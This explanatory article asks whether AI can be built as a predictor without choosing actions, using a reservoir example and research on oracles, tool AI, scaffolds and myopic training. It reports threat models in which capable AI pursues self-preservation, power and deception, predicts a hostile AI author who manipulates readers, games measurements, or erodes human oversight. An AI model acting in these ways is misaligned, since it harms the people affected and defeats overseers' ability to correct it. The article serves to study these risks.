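# Can an AI be built to predict futures without choosing among them?

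## What is the difference between predicting a future and choosing one?

An AI predictor is a system that outputs probabilities for events, including events that would follow a given action, but does not pick the action. An AI agent is a system whose outputs are selected for the outcomes they lead to, either because its designers built it to rank outputs by their results or because its training favoured outputs that had good results. A weather model is a predictor. A chess engine is an agent because it plays the move it rates most likely to win, though it is harmless because it can only make moves on a chessboard.

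Since the early 2010s, some AI safety researchers have argued that the most capable AI systems should be predictors. They worry that a very capable agent could steer events towards ends that nobody chose, and that people might be unable to stop it. They hope a predictor would provide much of what people want from such a system, including forecasts, diagnoses, explanations and warnings about other machines, while leaving the decisions to people. Designers can try to separate prediction from choice by limiting how many steps ahead the system plans, what it knows about the world, whether it ranks actions and carries one out, or what its training rewards. Other researchers doubt that any of these limits holds once a system is clever enough or someone wants to remove them.

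### States, actions and trajectories

The terms state, action and trajectory come from control theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. For example, an operator might set the release gate of a reservoir above a town once a week. The *state* is the situation at one moment, including the water level, the wetness of the ground and the season. An *action* is something the operator can do in that state, such as opening the gate halfway. The action and a good deal of chance determine the next state, and the operator acts again. A *trajectory* is one possible sequence of states and actions over time, which Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) write as (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) in *General agents contain world models*. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) uses the word only for sequences that really happened and calls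 simulated ones rollouts. The broader usage suits a discussion of predictors, since most of the trajectories a predictor deals with never happen.

A *world model* is an internal model that predicts how the environment changes, including in response to actions. It gives P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ if the current state is s and the action is a. Richens and colleagues count any approximation of these probabilities with bounded error as a world model. Zhu warns in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) that people also use the term for video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together.

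Zhu separates models that learn regularities from passive observation from models that predict how the environment responds to an action. In the dam's logbook, wide-open gates and floods may well appear together, because operators open the gate when a storm is coming. A model that learned only this pattern would predict a high chance of flooding when the gate is open, even though opening the gate lowers the risk. A useful predictor has to work out what would happen if the operator opened the gate.

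Richens and colleagues describe the environment as a standard decision process with the reward removed, so nothing so far makes one outcome preferable to another. A *goal* adds a preference. It is a condition that some trajectories meet and others fail, such as "no flood before September, and then a reservoir at least 80 per cent full". A *policy* is a rule that takes the goal and what the system has observed so far, and returns an action (or a probability for each action).

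*Planning* is computing a policy from a world model and a goal. In its simplest form, the system runs its world model forward under each candidate sequence of actions and keeps the sequence whose trajectories best meet the goal. The number of sequences grows quickly with their length. Choosing among three gate settings each week for ten weeks gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences. *Planning depth* is the number of successive steps or subgoals the system considers before it acts or answers, which is ten in this example. Engineers often use model predictive control, in which the system plans over such a window, carries out only the first step, takes new measurements and plans again. A system can also plan without an explicit search. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a chess program that explores a tree of moves with a neural network that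 proposes a move at once, having learned a kind of implicit planning in training.

### One reservoir, three settings

Cut the problem down to a single week and three gate settings, and suppose the world model yields these figures:

| Release setting | Probability of flood | Probability of shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Medium | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| High | 0.02 | 0.35 |

A predictor stops there. It returns P(outcome | action) for each action that somebody asks about. An agent goes on to return the action that scores best, and to score anything it needs a number for how bad each outcome would be. Say a flood costs 10 units and a shortage 4. The expected cost of a setting is then

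10 × P(flood | setting) + 4 × P(shortage | setting),

which comes to 3.08 for low, 1.40 for medium and 1.60 for high. The agent picks medium. Now say the town has bought a fleet of water tankers, so that a shortage costs only 1. The expected costs become 3.02, 1.10 and 0.55, and the agent picks high. No probability in the table has moved.

With the flood cost held at 10, the high setting is best if a shortage costs less than 3.2, medium is best between 3.2 and 25, and low is best above 25. So the same table can support any of the three settings, depending on the costs, which the predictor does not contain. A farmer who would lose an orchard to drought and a family living on the flood plain can agree on every figure in the table and still want different gate settings.

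A predictor may still need to understand a great deal about what people want. To forecast how the water board will vote, it needs a model of people with aims, some of whom may be bluffing. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases its case on the difference between a system that honestly predicts what agents do and what follows from it, and a system that makes predictions in order to influence what happens.

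### Ends that nobody chose

Leaving out how bad each outcome would be is inconvenient, but it is worth doing because people are bad at writing this down, and a capable agent acts on what they wrote, or on whatever its training put in place of it.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe two ways for this to go wrong. In *goal misspecification*, the stated goal can be read in a way its designers never intended. If an agent is told to minimise flooding at the town's gauge, it can succeed by sending the water down a valley without a gauge. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the stated goal may be fine, but the system learns a different one that happened to fit the training cases. A controller trained only on wet years might learn to keep the water level low, which looks the same as preventing floods until the first drought.

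A gate controller with either fault does some local damage before somebody switches it off. The worry is about systems that know a lot about the world, including about the people who could switch them off. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and gains resources. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues therefore expect such systems to pursue self-preservation and power as subgoals, even under innocent-looking instructions, and to use deception while they are still weaker than the people watching them. They argue for caution because they consider the harm extremely severe and its likelihood unknown.

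Bengio, Richardson and colleagues trace such worries to *implicit agency*, meaning goal-directed behaviour that a system picks up in training although nobody specified it. The design limits are meant to address this danger, but they leave more ordinary hazards in place. If the flood probability is wrong, the town may still be unprepared for a flood, and a person with bad intentions can use an accurate forecast to do harm.

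### Agency comes in degrees

Real systems have agency to different degrees. LawZero, a non-profit research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, breaks agency into three components, each of which can also vary. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls them affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. The scheme had appeared a year earlier in the paper by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, who credit the AI researchers David Krueger and Max Tegmark with the underlying ideas.

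*Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, a chess robot can move pieces, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues put a person with locked-in syndrome at the bottom of the range of affordances, since such a person may be highly intelligent but cannot act on the world.

*Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. Fornasiere and colleagues give a small example. A classifier trained with the ordinary log-likelihood score has no preference, since it scores best by matching the true frequencies, but giving one class double weight in the score creates a preference. Suppose the reservoir's developers double the weight on floods because they think missing a flood is worse than a false alarm. If p is the true probability of a flood, the output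 that now scores best is 2p / (1 + p). The flood figures for low, medium and high rise from 0.30, 0.10 and 0.02 to about 0.46, 0.18 and 0.04. An operator with the original costs of 10 and 4 who trusts the new table gets expected costs of 4.70, 2.22 and 1.79, and opens the gate to high, although medium has the lowest expected cost under the true probabilities. The developers have made the operator's choice through the training score, even though the system only outputs probabilities.

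*Intelligence* covers learning, memory and inference from what the system knows. More intelligence lets a system make finer and better-aimed choices. It also improves forecasts, so designers of predictors are reluctant to give it up.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues claimed in 2025 that a system needs all three components to pose the dangers they describe, so eliminating any one would deal with most kinds of loss of control. Fornasiere and colleagues made the weaker claim that removing one component "substantially reduces the associated risks". The weaker claim is easier to defend because a component that comes in degrees is seldom eliminated entirely. For example, a system with no network connection still affects what people do when they read its answers. Both papers propose restricting two components at once, and the earlier one gives redundancy as the reason.

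The limits that designers have proposed act on different components:

| What the designers limit | What that means at the reservoir | Component it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Planning depth | The system looks one week ahead instead of ten | Intelligence |
| World model | It has data on rainfall and rivers and none on the people who run the dam | Intelligence |
| Action selection | It prints probabilities, and a person sets the gate | Affordances, and goal-directedness in so far as the system no longer ranks outcomes |
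| Training signal | Developers score its forecasts against fixed records, never by what happened to the town after it issued them | Goal-directedness |
| Release of outputs | A guardrail, a check on predicted harm, blocks an answer when the risk is too high | Affordances |

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues include planning depth under intelligence because they treat planning as a special kind of reasoning. They think systems with narrow knowledge, even agentic ones, could be useful in fields such as driving or drug discovery, but they caution that several narrow systems with complementary skills might collude. Limiting a general-purpose system's knowledge makes its forecasts less useful. LawZero therefore cuts the other two components, but not intelligence, in its proposed Scientist AI, which developers would train only to estimate probabilities.

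### Oracles and tools

The idea of a machine that only answers questions is older than LawZero. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "Oracle AI", according to the *Oracle AI* entry on LessWrong, the online forum where much of the early debate took place. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. They examine various methods of controlling one and find that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges.

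In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend the institute, an AI safety organisation, to donors. One of his complaints was that it neglected the difference between a tool and an agent, an idea that Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces to a 2011 discussion between Karnofsky and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to take or ignore. On his account, tools and agents both start by calculating from their data which action would maximise some parameter. An agent then executes that action, while a tool reports it, along with its likely intermediate results and the other options that scored well.

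A tool's safety feature is the person who reads its plans and decides whether to act on them. *Tools versus agents*, a response to the essay, imagines an AI asked to prevent human suffering that comes up with two plans, one of which is to kill everyone. An agent that ranked this plan first would carry it out. A tool would only print the plan, and the person reading it would presumably reject it.

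Karnofsky thought his tool differed from an oracle. The oracles he had read about were confined agents whose goals gave them a motive to trick their keepers, whereas a tool would have no goals and so no such motive. He also thought people should picture advanced AI as working in tool mode by default, because practically all existing software could run that way. This turned out to be a poor guess about the industry. By 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues were describing the leading companies as focused on building generalist agents.

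His tool also does more than predict. At the reservoir it would print "medium" with the table underneath, and to do so it would need the costs. Much of the early criticism concerned what such a program would have to contain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute under criticism, published a reply a month later. LessWrong's *Tool AI* summarises his argument as saying that tool AI has similar difficulties of specification and safety. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one reader summed up the institute's position in a slogan, "Any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent", and suggested that somebody try to prove it as a theorem. Another commenter rejected the slogan and conceded that there might be some difference in safety, but argued that getting the mathematics right for a tool is not much easier than for an agent.

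The line between predicting and choosing is difficult to draw. Reporting is itself an action, and a program that picks its wording by how the reader will respond is selecting outputs for their outcomes, whether or not it controls the gate. A table of three settings is easy to read, but nobody will read 59,049 rows, so some procedure has to decide which ones to show, and a shortlist in order of expected cost is already most of a decision. The notation doesn't separate the two cleanly either. As Zhu points out, a policy is also a conditional probability, one that predicts the next action from the history and the task. A model fitted to a good operator's logbook forecasts what that operator would do, and connecting it to the gate motor turns the same output into decisions.

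Defining agency by what a system's outputs are selected for handles these cases better than defining it by what the outputs look like. But it is harder to apply, because two systems can print the same table even when their outputs are selected for different things. People also have reasons to turn a program that predicts into one that acts. A system administrator in the same comment thread described routinely writing a program to answer a question, then giving it the power to act once it answered reliably.

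## Why is a predictor so easily turned into an agent?

Leaving action selection out of a system takes no engineering, and adding it later is easy. The predictor at the reservoir returns flood and shortage probabilities for each gate setting. It has no code to rank the settings and move the gate, but somebody could write that code in an afternoon. People can also get an agent's behaviour out of a predictor without such code, by asking it to continue the writing of people who are pursuing goals, or by doing whatever its answers suggest.

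### A loop around the predictor

Suppose the water board has access to a predictor and would like the gate to run itself. A programmer could write a script that does the following every Monday:

1. Read the water level, the wetness of the ground and the date.
2. List the possible gate settings.
3. Ask the predictor for the probability of a flood and of a shortage under each setting.
4. Multiply each probability by its cost and add up the results.
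5. Send the setting with the lowest total to the gate motor.

With the costs used earlier, 10 for a flood and 4 for a shortage, the script opens the gate to medium. The predictor itself is unchanged. It answers the same three questions an operator would have asked, and the company that trained it cannot tell from the questions whether the answers go to a person or a motor. But the predictor and the script together are an agent, because the script selects its output for the outcome it leads to. The agent's goal consists of the two costs, which the programmer typed in.

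Engineers call such a script a *scaffold*, meaning ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly and can connect it to tools. Commercial agents have much larger scaffolds, but the arrangement is similar. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on language models and language games, describes these agents as language models inside software that prompts them repeatedly, stores memories and lets them use tools. OpenAI, for example, launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026. They ran on GPT-6 Astra, a model the company already had, and each had its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). By November OpenAI was sending some of their tasks to cheaper models, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. So engineers can swap the model and keep the same agent, and a good part of what makes a Dot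 an agent is ordinary software. Models like these have had a lot of training beyond prediction, though, and a pure predictor might do worse in their place.

*Asymmetric Communication* concludes that agentic AI is really delegated human agency, because people set the objectives, the constraints and the conditions for stopping. This seems right about responsibility, since the water board has to answer for it if the script floods the town. It is less reassuring about safety, because a person can write down the wrong objective and the loop will still pursue it. Safety researchers accept that careful people may build the loop too, and LawZero itself plans to build agents out of its predictor.

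### What search does to small errors

A predictor that is accurate enough to advise a person may be too unreliable to guide a search. Suppose a script generates 10,000 plans for running the dam over a season, only 10 of them good. The predictor correctly classes all 10 as good, but it also classes 1 per cent of the other 9,990, or about 100, as good. If the script carries out one of these roughly 110 plans at random, it picks a bad one about 91 per cent of the time.

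An engineer might use the same predictor but ask only about plans she has already thought through, half of which are good. Out of 100 such plans, the predictor approves all 50 good ones and an average of 0.5 bad ones, so about 1 per cent of the approved plans are bad. The predictor's error rate is the same as with the script, but the engineer filtered the plans first. To do as well as the engineer, the script would need a predictor that wrongly approves only about one bad plan in 100,000.

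Picking the plan with the best score, as the gate script does, has a similar problem. Suppose all the plans are equally good, and the predictor's estimates of their scores contain independent, bell-shaped errors. The plan with the best estimated score is then the one with the largest error in its favor. With three plans, the winner looks better than it is by about 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average. With the 59,049 ten-week sequences of gate settings, the figure is about 4.3. So the more plans the script compares, the more it overrates the one it picks. Real errors are rarely independent, and similar plans tend to share the same error. This makes the effect smaller, but it can also make a whole family of plans look better than they are.

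Better predictions do not always help, because a predictor can correctly forecast a measurement that doesn't reflect what people care about. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of how people might safely use language models as predictors, discusses an example from Paul Christiano and colleagues in which a predictor forecasts what a set of cameras will show. Someone who always picks the action after which the cameras are most likely to show happy people may well end up with people who only look happy on camera, even if every forecast is correct. At the dam, a plan that lets silt bury the flood gauge would score very well if plans were judged by their predicted gauge readings. An engineer would probably never think to propose it, but a script that lists every possible plan would include it.

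A human reviewer who catches 99% of bad plans could rescue the search by reducing the 100 bad plans to about one, alongside the 10 good ones. But this works only if the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the predictor's, and the only bad plans that reach the reviewer are ones that looked good to a capable system.

### Continuing the writing of people with goals

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge amount of human writing, and people mostly write because they want something. They haggle, apply for grants, and log the commands they used to repair a server. A model that predicts this kind of text well can produce the next offer or command without being given a list of actions or a way to score them. Gwern thought the danger of planners inside tool AIs was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained only to predict text, proved so good at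 imitating agents.

Imitation by itself reproduces the average skill of the people in the data. To get something better, a user can condition the model on success, for example by starting a document with "Log of the best-run dam in the country". By Bayes' rule, a good predictor then gives each action the probability

P(action | situation, success) ∝ P(action | situation) × P(success | situation, action).

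The first factor on the right is what people usually do, and the second is how well it works. Suppose that half of all operators keep the gate on low, 40 per cent keep it on medium and 10 per cent keep it on high. Using the flood and shortage figures from the earlier table, and assuming that the two never strike in the same week, the chance of a week without either is 0.68, 0.80 and 0.63. The table shows what the model predicts when the user asks for the log of an operator who had one good week, and of one who had ten in a row, if the weeks are independent and operators never change their setting:

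| Gate setting | Usual practice | Given one good week | Given ten good weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 47% | 19% |
| Medium | 40% | 44% | 79% |
| High | 10% | 9% | 2% |

If a user asks the model for a document that reports one good week, that week is only weak evidence about which setting was used, so the model predicts something close to the usual setting. Ten good weeks are rare, so asking for ten shifts the prediction towards the setting most likely to produce them. The more impressive the success the user asks for, the more the output resembles a planner's, even though the model is still only predicting a document.

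Researchers have built systems on this principle. *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, an entry in a contest on designing AI that accepts correction and shutdown, describes the decision transformer, a model trained on sequences of play labelled with the reward still to come. A user who wants strong chess sets the label high, and the model predicts the moves that would accompany that reward. It can play at any level found in its training data, and somewhat above the highest.

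A model that learns to act from other people's records can mistake its own actions for evidence about the world. Open gates and storms go together in the dam's logbook, so the words "opened fully" are evidence of a storm. A model that has just written those words itself may still treat them as evidence and continue as though a storm were coming. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind, calls such errors self-delusions and lists them among the problems that might hold back today's methods, though newer models have improved somewhat.

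### Whose writing does the model predict?

*Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes using imitation while avoiding direct planning. It treats a pretrained language model as predicting what a camera will record, where the "camera" is the whole process by which text from the world ends up in the training data. A prompt serves as an observation that the camera has recorded certain words, and the model infers what sort of world would produce them and predicts what would come next. Users would describe situations in which skilled people do valuable work with no powerful AI around, and the model would predict what those people write. The paper's main example of such work is AI safety research.

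The paper reports a test of this on GPT-3.5. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there is no single solution, which is what an article with that title would probably say. When the prompt put "ARC Technical Report" before the title (ARC is a research group in the field), the model wrote the introduction to a report that claimed to present a solution. The test also shows a limit of the method, since the user can condition on a document that claims to solve the problem but not on the problem being solved.

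The greatest risk the paper describes is that the model attributes the text it is predicting to an AI. In 1990 only a brilliant person could have played an exceptionally strong game of chess, but by 2022 the player of such a game was almost certainly a computer. The same will happen with essays and research. Asking a model for outstanding work will then mean asking it to imitate an AI, which may be hostile. In one of the paper's tests, a version of GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and then named its author as "an AI writer".

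To illustrate how this could go wrong with made-up numbers, suppose the model gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that people will solve the alignment problem within a year, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hostile superintelligent AI is already operating in secret. Suppose also that such an AI would certainly publish a fake solution to manipulate its readers. Then a document claiming a full solution is about ten times as likely to be fake as real, and the model's best prediction is what the hostile AI would write. Even a model that isn't superintelligent could make a dangerous attempt at writing it. The user can't push the chance of a hostile AI below 1 in 1,000 by adding other observations to the prompt, because such an AI could fake any of them.

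The paper names two further major risks. In a self-fulfilling prophecy, the model picks a forecast that will come true because people act on it. In what the paper calls anthropic capture, the model treats its data as coming from a simulation and starts predicting whatever the simulation's operators would make it see.

The paper's remedies mostly consist of asking for more likely things. Users can describe a world in which a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, so that few AIs exist, or ask only for work that people could plausibly have done. The paper also recommends running many short requests in parallel and not feeding the answers back in, since a year's research that appears overnight looks like the work of an AI. Agent products do nearly the opposite, feeding a model its own output for hours at a time in the role of an AI assistant. The paper considers it highly unsafe to have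 a predictor predict an AI at all. Its case for the hostile-author problem rests on argument and a few GPT-3.5 transcripts, so it gives a reason to worry about powerful predictors but doesn't show that the problem has occurred.

*Using predictors in corrigible systems* takes a more hopeful view. A model does not acquire a wish to poison anyone by predicting a poisoner's letters. The letters serve the poisoner's goal, but the model may have no goal beyond getting the next word right. An ideal predictor could not pursue a hidden aim through its outputs without making its probabilities less accurate, which training would penalize. It would also have no reason to disguise its internal workings, so researchers could in principle inspect them and discover an ulterior motive behind the text.

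This distinction matters in practice because if the aims belong only to the character, a new prompt removes them, and the model does nothing to prevent anyone from switching it off. But as the essay concedes, dangerous instructions do the same harm to those who follow them whether or not the model shares the aims behind them. The same is true when a scaffold runs the poisoner's commands. The argument also applies only to an ideal predictor, and the essay points out that OpenAI's fine-tuning of GPT-4 made its probabilities less accurate. Whether training can give a predictor goals of its own is a separate question.

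### When the best advice is to let the machine act

Stuart Armstrong, who had worked with Bostrom on oracles, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool AI's advice may lead its users to turn it into an agent. Suppose people ask the tool for the best realistic plan for reaching some goal with the resources they have. A good plan uses the most effective resources, including the tool itself, which is clever and fast. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step need not be explicit in the plan. It could be a side effect of a complicated scheme, or the plan could get people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its suggestions. Armstrong called the argument "somewhat weaker" than a related one about AI systems with modest goals.

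One commenter objected that a tool given a finite task and told to stop afterwards would not create an agent, because the agent would keep running after the tool was supposed to stop. The reply was that stopping after suggesting a plan doesn't limit what the plan contains. Another commenter asked for a specific system and a probability, saying that without them the warning seemed no better than the claim that a particle accelerator might swallow the Earth. Nobody in the discussion gave such an estimate.

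A more basic reply is that Armstrong's tool already does more than predict. To find the best plan, it has to generate plans and rank them by their results, which is all of action selection except carrying out the winner. Karnofsky's tool did this too, and Gwern gives a related warning that any intelligent tool will contain search processes and planners. In contrast, a system that only answers questions of the form "what happens if we do this?" never proposes anything, so it has no reason to recommend itself or anything else.

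The reply is sound, but it does not stop people from asking the predictor about itself. The water board might ask how likely a flood would be if the script ran the gate, compared with an operator who visits once a week. An honest predictor might well answer 3 per cent with the script and 10 per cent with the operator, since the script can adjust the gate every hour. The board would then have a good reason to connect the motor. A commenter on *Tools want to become agents* raised a problem that arises whatever the tool's motives, asking how anyone would stop people from gradually giving a tool more agency if each step looks sensible.

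Constant advice can shift decisions to the machine even if no one gives it the means to act. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) sets out a mathematical model in which whoever can reach the goal soonest ends up setting the policy. In this model, when people are unsure of their goals and have a powerful tool, the tool sets the policy and the people become its instruments. To take the policy back, they would have to rebuild the tool's own model in their heads, and it may be far too large for that. The paper cites the decline in spatial memory among users of satellite navigation as evidence that opaque tools leave people with little to rebuild from. This supports only part of the model, because losing one's sense of direction is very different from losing control of one's goals. Gwern had already observed that drivers who follow Google Maps become appendages of the software.

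### Why people want the loop

None of this would matter much if people preferred predictors. Gwern argues that they don't, and gives two main reasons.

One reason is that an agent is more useful. People want the profit from a trade, not just excellent advice on which share to buy in the next few microseconds. Having a person approve each action also slows the process down, and the temptation to drop the approval grows as the machine gets faster. If a machine takes ten minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes another ten to approve it, dropping the approval doubles the speed. If a better machine needs only one minute, dropping the approval makes the process eleven times as fast.

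Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of programs. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. By about 2007, losses were often the human partner's fault, sometimes because of a misplaced click. Chess is a favourable case for the argument because its goal is fixed and its rules are complete. People might still contribute to decisions that lack those features, such as whose land to flood.

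Gwern's other reason is that a system that can act can also choose the data it learns from. At the dam, an agent could try different gate settings in dry weeks and observe the effects downstream, while a predictor could learn only from the settings the operators happened to try. Statisticians have long known that a trial that adapts as results come in can reach an answer with a fraction of the subjects a fixed trial needs. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent never performs worse than a tool, because it can always decline to act and then performs just as well. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also compares only performance, so it doesn't address the worry that an agent that could behave like a tool won't do so.

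Many of Gwern's examples of useful "actions" take place inside the computer. A network can choose which part of an image to examine closely, or how long to compute before answering. These choices are meant to make the answer more accurate, and a system can make them and still be a predictor in the sense used here. The learning argument is strongest where getting good data requires experiments in the outside world.

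The computer scientist Boaz Barak has replied to Gwern that tools and agents are better understood as specialists than as competitors. He accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he does not insist on keeping a human in the loop. But he thinks it is hard to find a better way to turn computation into capability than training a very large model to predict a fixed body of data. He describes GPT-3.5 as a pretrained predictor, which took 99.9 per cent of the computation, plus a light adapter that turned it into a useful chatbot.

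If Barak is right, agents do not have to be better learners than predictors, and people who wanted only forecasts could have very capable predictors. But his figures also suggest that turning a predictor into an agent takes little extra work, because 99.9 per cent of the work of building a chatbot is done once the predictor exists.

The balance has moved since GPT-3.5. Genewein and colleagues report that compute-intensive reinforcement learning in artificial environments has started to play a major role in training language models. They give no percentages, so it is unclear how far off Barak's figure now is. The change favours Gwern's view that learning by acting adds something that prediction on fixed data does not. But Genewein and colleagues also describe today's practice as the old paradigm with many parts added, and companies still build on a large pretrained predictor.

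### The market in 2026

Gwern's forecast about demand has held up fairly well. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects, all without being asked. Forlini reports that in December the company extended them from subscribers paying $100 a month to those paying $20. A month earlier, the head of its consumer business had said this would take a breakthrough in efficiency. OpenAI now says its newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks, such as booking classes and ordering groceries.

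Meta's rival agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer people use it regularly. Just over 3 million prompted it at least once a week, according to The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which used internal data from a few weeks after the launch.

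Companies can also charge for what an agent gets done. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta plans to take a fee from businesses when its agent, Muse, helps them complete a sale. Meta's chief executive expects the agent to bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps, according to Bell (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. Under such a fee, a company earns nothing from correctly predicting which shoes somebody will like until the person buys them. It therefore has a reason to select the system's outputs for their outcomes, and selecting outputs this way makes the system an agent.

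The evidence from businesses is more mixed. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), McKinsey's annual survey, found that 40 per cent of respondents from large organisations were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent the year before. The share stayed at 22 per cent among smaller organisations. Only 37 per cent of all respondents credited AI of any kind with an effect on operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Since the use of agents has grown without a matching rise in reported effects on profit, businesses that hold back may not yet be at a competitive disadvantage.

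### How long does the person stay in the loop?

A system could act on a person's behalf and still leave the important choices to that person, and many users seem to want this. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) studied people's preferences about AI agents. Participants judged how much work an AI should do separately from who should have authority over consequential decisions. Some also valued taking part in an activity for its own sake. The study recommends agents with adjustable limits, including points where they must ask for approval. Gwern's claim that users want agents is therefore too coarse, since people may want an AI to run errands without letting it decide which ones to run.

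Some firms have become more cautious as well. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75 per cent of respondents said that they let some changes to their live systems go through with automated checks but no human review, or were working towards this within a year. In August, 56 per cent did. Opinions seldom move by 19 points in a month, so a different mix of respondents may explain part of the drop. The August figure is still a majority, though only among firms that had already chosen to use agents.

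Genewein and colleagues think the systems with the greatest impact will probably be fully autonomous agents. They accept that a highly capable system need not be an agent, and they discuss oracles and LawZero's proposal as alternatives. But human feedback is slow and expensive, and they consider the economic and practical pressure to reduce oversight a significant driver of autonomy. Their forecast is a judgement, and the August survey shows that firms can move away from autonomy for a while. However, if machines keep getting faster, a ten-minute approval will take up a growing share of the time each task needs, which supports their view.

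A person may also stay in the loop but no longer be much use there. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review research on how people supervise automated systems. Agents ask for permission so often that users develop approval fatigue and stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will follow its stated plan, or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also get less practice at the work itself, so they become worse at spotting mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that the more a system can do by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

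Mitchell and colleagues think that better design could slow the decline, for instance through deliberate pauses, rotating shifts and regular practice without the AI. Each of these takes up some of the time that the agent was supposed to save. A dam operator who has stopped reading plans before approving them no longer filters out the bad ones, which still make up about 100 of the 110 plans that reach the desk.

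## Can an AI's planning depth be limited?

An operator who no longer reads season-long plans might still be able to check a plan for one week. A system that plans only a week ahead also has little to gain from a scheme whose benefits come months later, such as letting silt bury the flood gauge. Several research groups have therefore tried to limit planning depth, and others have measured it in current models.

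People often confuse two limits on planning. The *training horizon* is the span of time over which training scores a system's results. *Computational depth* is how many steps the system can work through before it answers. The two can differ. Suppose engineers write a table with one gate setting for each month and adjust it until it gives the best results over fifty years of simulated weather. The training horizon is fifty years, but the finished controller doesn't look ahead at all, since it only reads the date and looks up a setting. The reverse can happen with a chess program that learns to guess a grandmaster's next move. Its training scores one move at a time, but to guess well it may have to work out what the grandmaster saw eight moves ahead.

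### Rewarding only the present step

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards that follow an action, usually giving less weight to later ones:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one. *Myopic training* sets γ to zero, so it rewards each output only for its immediate result.

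Suppose a gate controller could release water in a way that covers the gauge with silt. The release loses the controller 1 point in the first week, but the buried gauge then shows calm conditions, which earns an extra 0.5 points in each of the next nine weeks. With γ at 1, the scheme gains a net 3.5 points, so ordinary training will reinforce it if the controller ever happens to try it. Myopic training counts only the lost point, so it discourages the scheme.

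Training a language model on a fixed body of text is also myopic in this sense. The training scores each guess at the next word against text that is already written, so the guess can't make later words easier to predict. This protection weakens when a system learns from live data, because its outputs may then affect its later inputs.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news recommender that is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away users who are hard to predict. Myopic training is supposed to hide the second option from the learner, because the benefit comes only later.

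To check whether it does, they had a learner play the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Each defection gains half a point now and loses a full point on the next move. A learner with γ at zero should therefore defect every time. Cooperation is a bad sign in this test because it means the learner is giving up immediate reward for later reward.

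A simple learning algorithm almost always defected, as intended. The problem appeared when the researchers added population-based training, a common method that trains several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still had γ at zero, but those that happened to cooperate tended to earn more over time, so the selection step copied them, and large populations often ended up cooperating.

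Another algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes failed without any selection among copies. It estimates the average reward of each action, and it mostly repeats its last action. Most of its cooperation therefore follows cooperation and earns 0, while most of its defection follows defection and earns −0.5. As a result, even a learner that ignores the future can estimate that cooperating is at least as good as defecting. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

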